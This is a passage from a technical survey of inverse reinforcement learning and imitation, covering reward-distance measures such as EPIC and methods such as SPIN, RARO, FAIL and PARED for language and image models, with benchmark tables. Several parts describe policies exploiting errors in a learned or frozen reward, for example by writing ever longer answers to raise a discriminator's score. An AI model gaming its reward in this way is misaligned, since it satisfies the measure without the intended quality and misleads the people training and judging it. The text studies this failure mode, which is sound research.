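where the controls are the copied policy and the constant reward. For AIRL on the disabled ant, with the copied policy as the only control, this is (130.3 + 58.8) / (315.5 + 58.8), or 51%. A constant reward that kept the robot upright might have scored more than −58.8, which would lower the figure.

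| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copied policy succeeds | The change was too mild to test the reward |
| The constant reward does as well as the learned one | Longer or shorter episodes account for the success |
| Training on the true reward fails | The algorithm or the number of steps is inadequate |
| The learned reward works only in the original environment | It has absorbed the old dynamics, or is wrong in states that the old policy never reached |
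| The learned reward rises while the true score falls | The new policy is exploiting errors in the reward |

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to train on. A direct measure of success, such as how often the robot reaches the goal, can replace it for scoring, and a hand-written reward known to work in the changed environment can replace it as the training reference. It is best to save at least one kind of change for the final test, since a reward chosen because it worked with shorter legs may not work on a slippery floor.

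### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training so many policies is expensive. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance between rewards that needs no training, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first replaces each reward r with a version that shaping cannot affect:

r(s, a, s′) + expected value of [γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)].

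Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from fixed distributions. If r is pure shaping, all the terms cancel and the result is zero. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

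The result depends heavily on the chosen transitions. In the earlier two-button example, where γ = 0 because the task ends after one step, we can compare the reward for pressing left with the reward for reaching the goal.

| Transitions compared, in equal numbers | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring: left reaches the goal, right does not | 1 | 0 |
| All four combinations of button and outcome | 0 | 0.71 |
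| Swapped wiring: right reaches the goal, left does not | −1 | 1 |

A distance calculated only on data from the original environment would therefore miss the error that makes the reward fail in a new one. Including all conceivable transitions avoids this, but it also counts disagreements about transitions that can never happen.

The EPIC distance can also be small when the learned reward has a rare but serious error. Suppose the true reward is 0 for half of 10,000 transitions and 1 for the rest, and the learned reward differs only in giving 3 instead of 0 to one transition. Ignoring the shaping adjustment, the distance is only 0.03. But if an agent can repeat that transition indefinitely, a policy trained on the learned reward will repeat it and earn no true reward. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a policy can lose when the distance is small, but the bound is weak when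 the policy concentrates on transitions that are rare in the comparison.

EPIC also does not measure how easily a policy can be trained on a reward. A reward given only at the goal and a shaped version that guides the learner there have a distance of zero, although a new policy may learn quickly from the shaped version and never find the goal with the other. Without a true reward, a user can only compare learned rewards with one another. A large distance between rewards from two training runs is good evidence that at least one is wrong, but a small distance may mean only that both rewards encode the same environment dynamics.

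## Applying the methods to language and image models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing an answer is a control task like driving. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each token of an expert's written answers, is therefore behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) describe this correspondence in *Inverse-RLignment* and point out that the dynamics are deterministic and known. Generating practice answers therefore requires only computation. Judging them is harder because nobody has a formula for helpfulness and a score usually makes sense only for a complete answer.

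### What matching can add to fine-tuning

In driving, matching the expert's states corrects a weakness of cloning. In text this argument is weaker, because each state contains everything written so far and can be reached in only one way. The forward KL divergence between the occupancy measures of the expert and the model then reduces to

Σ γᵏ × (divergence between their choices of token k, averaged over the expert's texts),

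which is cloning's objective with slightly less weight on later tokens. For complete answers without discounting, Sun and van der Schaar show that minimising forward KL is exactly supervised fine-tuning.

Any improvement must therefore have another source. A different divergence can help when the model cannot reproduce the expert, such as when a small model learns from a large one. Regularisation can stop the model from memorising a small dataset. The model can also learn from practice what follows from its own mistakes, although it cannot delete a wrong token. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that practice added little in their experiments because the model cannot undo its mistakes.

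### Turning demonstrations into a score

Most of the adversarial methods follow GAIL's loop, with whole answers in place of state-action pairs.

1. Collect prompts with an expert answer to each, and usually fine-tune the model on them first.
2. Have the model write several answers of its own to each prompt.
3. Train a discriminator, often a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to score the expert's answers above the model's.
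4. Make the tokens of the model's higher-scoring answers more probable and those of its lower-scoring answers less probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
5. Retrain the discriminator on fresh answers and repeat.

For step 4, many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the scores of all the answers to one prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and each answer is rewarded only once, so the sign of the reward no longer favours long episodes as it did in GAIL. A drawback of the division is that two answers scoring 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same update as two scoring 0 and 10. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion of scores into updates as the key challenge for such methods.

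A discriminator may also learn to recognise an answer's author instead of its quality. The expert is often a person or a stronger model, with characteristic verbs and formatting. Sun and van der Schaar avoid this by training the discriminator to tell the model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. Both sets have similar quirks, so they differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. When they used discriminators to choose the best of several answers, this one outperformed two trained with the expert's own answers as positive examples.

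### Gains without practice

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn so that it can train on recorded answers alone. For each recorded token, the model minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ [log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²,

where v is a value computed from the model's own outputs. The first term is ordinary cloning. The bracket is a rescaled version of IQ-Learn's implied reward, so the second term discourages extreme rewards, and setting λ to 0 gives back cloning.

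In tests on summarising, translation and school mathematics, IQ-Learn improved task scores slightly over cloning and made the answers noticeably more varied. The tests used T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Adding the model's own answers to the training data increased the variety further but barely changed accuracy in mathematics. It also made training much slower. On the smallest T5 model, a cloning update took 189 milliseconds and an IQ-Learn update 196, but generating a batch of new answers took another 443.

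Practice therefore explains little of the improvement in accuracy. Regularisation is a more likely cause, as in Li and colleagues' critique of ValueDICE. On small subsets of a news-summary dataset, the cloned models overfitted and got worse during training, while those trained with the extra term did not. A simple bonus for randomness did not have the same effect. GAIL itself worked on T5 only when it started from a cloned model, and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

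### Practising against an earlier copy

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, needs no separate discriminator. In each round, the current model writes answers to the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset. A new copy then learns to raise the probability of the expert's answers, relative to the old model, and to lower that of the old model's answers. In the ideal case the result is

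new probability ∝ old probability × (expert's probability / old probability)^(1/λ).

In the two-action problem, the model starts by choosing the actions with probabilities 50/50, while the expert's are 80/20. One round moves the model to 80/20 if λ = 1, only to 67/33 if λ = 2, and past the expert to 94/6 if λ = 0.5. Once the model matches the expert, the update leaves it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. Training longer on the first round's answers did not reach the second round's score, which suggests that fresh answers from the current model contribute to the gains, as do extra updates. SPIN also uses computation to generate those answers, which the comparison does not control for. The improvement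 shrank with each round, as expected of a method that can at best match its data. The paper describes the data as human-annotated, but the dialogues came from an OpenAI model, so the limit was the quality of that model's answers.

### Learning from a stronger model's text

Distillation trains a small student model on the output of a larger teacher. When only the teacher's text is available, the usual method is to fine-tune on it, which *SODA* (2026) calls simple, stable and widely adopted. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced two of three passes through the data with adversarial training. Its discriminator minimises −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), where σ is the logistic function, so each teacher answer counts as the winner of a comparison, as the better of two trajectories does in T-REX.

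The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The Dolly prompts come from a different dataset than the training prompts.

| Student | Test prompts | Before | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Same source | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Dolly | 45.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Same source | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
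| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Dolly | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 49.8 |

The improvement carries over to new kinds of prompt, where fine-tuning made both students slightly worse. But the larger student outscored its teacher, which should not happen if the method only matched the teacher. Its answers to prompts from the training source averaged 439 tokens, against the teacher's 329 and the fine-tuned student's 319, so GPT-4o's scores may partly reflect length. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons, though people may also favor longer answers.

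Chi and colleagues attribute the gain to the student concentrating on the parts of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce. In a toy test, a student whose distribution had a single peak learned from a teacher whose distribution had several. Fine-tuning spread the student over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part it could match. The fine-tuned language models also shared more short phrases with the teacher than the adversarially trained ones did, but scored lower. Both methods used the same number of updates, but adversarial training took more computation because it generates eight answers per prompt and updates a second network.

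### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many demonstrations contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it, so most of the expert's actions are missing and cloning can't copy them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that scores only the final answer and lets the model find its own reasoning. RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic reads the expert's answer and the policy's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, the policy earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and each gets a partial reward for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward mostly noise.

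The table gives accuracy on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24) and DeepMath (general mathematics), and the share of the model's poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the expert's answer was the better one in each pair, and the model's own was the worse.

| Task and model size | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO, best of three rounds | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
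|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | not applicable |

DPO also uses the model's own answers, so some training on them is not enough to explain RARO's lead. Much of the lead on Countdown comes from longer reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% at every token limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens per problem and 61.3% with 4,096. The model trained with RARO had learned to try a combination and start again when the result was too high, which let it recover from mistakes without deleting anything.

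The mathematics results may overstate the critic's ability, since it sees the expert's answer and can check whether the policy's answer matches. Poetry is a better test of whether the critic can judge answers that can't be checked, although those results depend on GPT-5's preferences. The method is also sensitive to design choices. On DeepMath with the smallest model, removing the critic's store of past answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning.

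Complete solutions allow a more detailed reward. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the intermediate results of a reference solution, such as the lemmas in a proof. Each segment of the learner's reasoning earns a reward based on how many new intermediate results it reaches. If one lemma depends on another, a learner that proves the later one by a different route gets credit for both, and reaching the final answer earns full credit. The best policy is then one that always solves the problem, even if its route differs from the expert's.

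This shows what demonstrations can add to learning by practice, although it is not distribution matching because it ignores how often the expert takes each action. Suppose the model reaches each point with probability 0.9 once it has reached the earlier ones. If only the final answer earns a reward, going from 50 points to 100 weakens the training signal, relative to its noise, by a factor of about 14. If the reward is the total number of points reached, the factor is about 1.4. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, rewarding only the final answer made no progress, while rewarding segments raised the success rate. Both methods used practice, so the difference came from the intermediate results.

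### Images

Flow-matching models generate an image by turning random noise into a picture in small steps. The state is the unfinished picture, and each step is an action. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model, FLUX, on 13,000 pictures from a stronger Google model, one for each prompt. Because the steps are differentiable, the discriminator's gradient can pass directly into the image model. GAIL could not do this with a robot because the robot's dynamics were unknown. A second version of FAIL uses the discriminator's output only as a reward.

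On a benchmark of how well pictures follow their prompts, the original model scored 51.8 and the fine-tuned model scored 58.2. The reward version reached 64.8 after 400 steps, and the gradient version reached 63.4 after 800. DPO on freshly generated pictures reached 62.8 without a discriminator, so most of the gain over fine-tuning comes from training on the model's own pictures and the computation this requires. The discriminator may help because it can give a good picture from the model a high score, whereas DPO always treats the model's picture as the worse one.

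The faster reward version collapsed after about 450 steps, while the gradient version was still improving at 2,000. Neither version could give FLUX skills it largely lacked. The gradient version raised the score for legible text in pictures from 32 to 53, but a leading model scored 76.

### Optimising against a frozen reward

Retraining the discriminator keeps correcting the reward but does not produce a fixed reward that can be reused. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a reward simple enough to inspect. Its discriminator uses only eight features of an answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and the length. A larger language model supplies the two scores, so the reward does not come from demonstrations alone.

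A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children. A Gemini model then compared each trained model's answers to new prompts with those of the original model. The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, and adding PARED after fine-tuning raised this to 85.8%. Training the fine-tuned model directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no reward learned from demonstrations, gave only 73.8%. On a Gemma model, training directly on the scores did better than PARED, winning 75.9% compared with 61.8%. Closer matching to the demonstrations does not explain PARED's improvement on Qwen, because PARED moved the fine-tuned model's answers further from the demonstrations on the eight features.

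Three of the studies compare a frozen reward with one that they kept updating.

| Experiment | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, distillation | Exploited after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens | Stable for thousands of steps |
| Wiliński and colleagues, all eight features | Answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens; 58.1% wins | Answers stayed near 648 tokens; 85.8% wins |
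| Wiliński and colleagues, length removed | 83.7% wins | 84.6% wins |
| Ma and colleagues, gradient version | Prompt-following score of 59.8 after 50 steps, 58.0 after 400 | 62.2 after 400 steps |

In the second row, the frozen discriminator eventually scored the model's answer above an expert's in about 92% of random pairs. A model that matched the expert would score higher in about half, so a much higher rate is a useful warning sign. The discriminator had learned that the expert's answers were longer, which was true of the original data, and training against it pushed the model to write ever longer ones. Once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen reward worked almost as well as the updated one. A frozen reward can therefore work, but only if the model can't easily raise its score by exploiting one of the inputs, and it may take a failed run to find out which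 inputs allow this.

Choosing among answers tests a learned reward less severely than training on it does. On held-out prompts, PARED's discriminators ranked an expert's answer above a model's in 83% of pairs for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 answers from one model, the judge preferred the choice to a random alternative only 58% of the time. Telling an expert's answer from a model's is easier than ranking similar answers from one model. RARO's critic did better, raising the smallest model's accuracy on new DeepMath problems from 41.3% to 53.6% by running a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each problem.

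The rewards that Wulfmeier and colleagues extracted also carried over to new prompts, to varying degrees. Their rank correlation with standard quality measures was up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics, where the measure depends only on the final number. The training behind these rewards included some of the model's own answers, and without them the correlations were inconsistent across tasks. The same calculation on a cloned model gave correlations near zero.

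### Demonstrations or preference comparisons

The usual alternative to learning a reward from demonstrations is to learn it from people's choices between pairs of answers. Sun and van der Schaar compared the two by using each reward to pick the best of several answers from the same fine-tuned model. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also judged the results.

| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
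|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |
| Demonstration reward against fine-tuning alone | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
| Preference reward against fine-tuning alone | 49% / 26% / 25% | 94% / 4% / 2% |

The demonstration reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. Part of its success may come from GPT-4 favouring answers that resemble its own. The kind of data and the skill of its source both varied in the comparison, so it does not show that a person's time is better spent writing answers than comparing them. The large margins over fine-tuning partly reflect extra computation, because the fine-tuned model's answers were not selected from several attempts.

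Other comparisons with DPO provide less evidence about human preferences than they seem to. SPIN matched a model trained by DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs after one round and beat it after two, but GPT-4 had rated those pairs. Cai, Wiliński and Ma, with their colleagues, gave DPO the expert's answer as the winner and the model's as the loser, so they were comparing two ways of using the same demonstrations.

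Demonstrations and preference data can also be combined. Ma and colleagues trained FLUX with HPSv3, a frozen reward model of human preferences for images, with their discriminator, and with both. Training with HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score to 12.2, compared with 10.8 for the discriminator alone, but gave a lower prompt-following score (58.5 versus 62.2). Using both gave 12.9 on HPSv3 and 60.9 on prompt-following, so adding the demonstrations improved both scores over HPSv3 alone.
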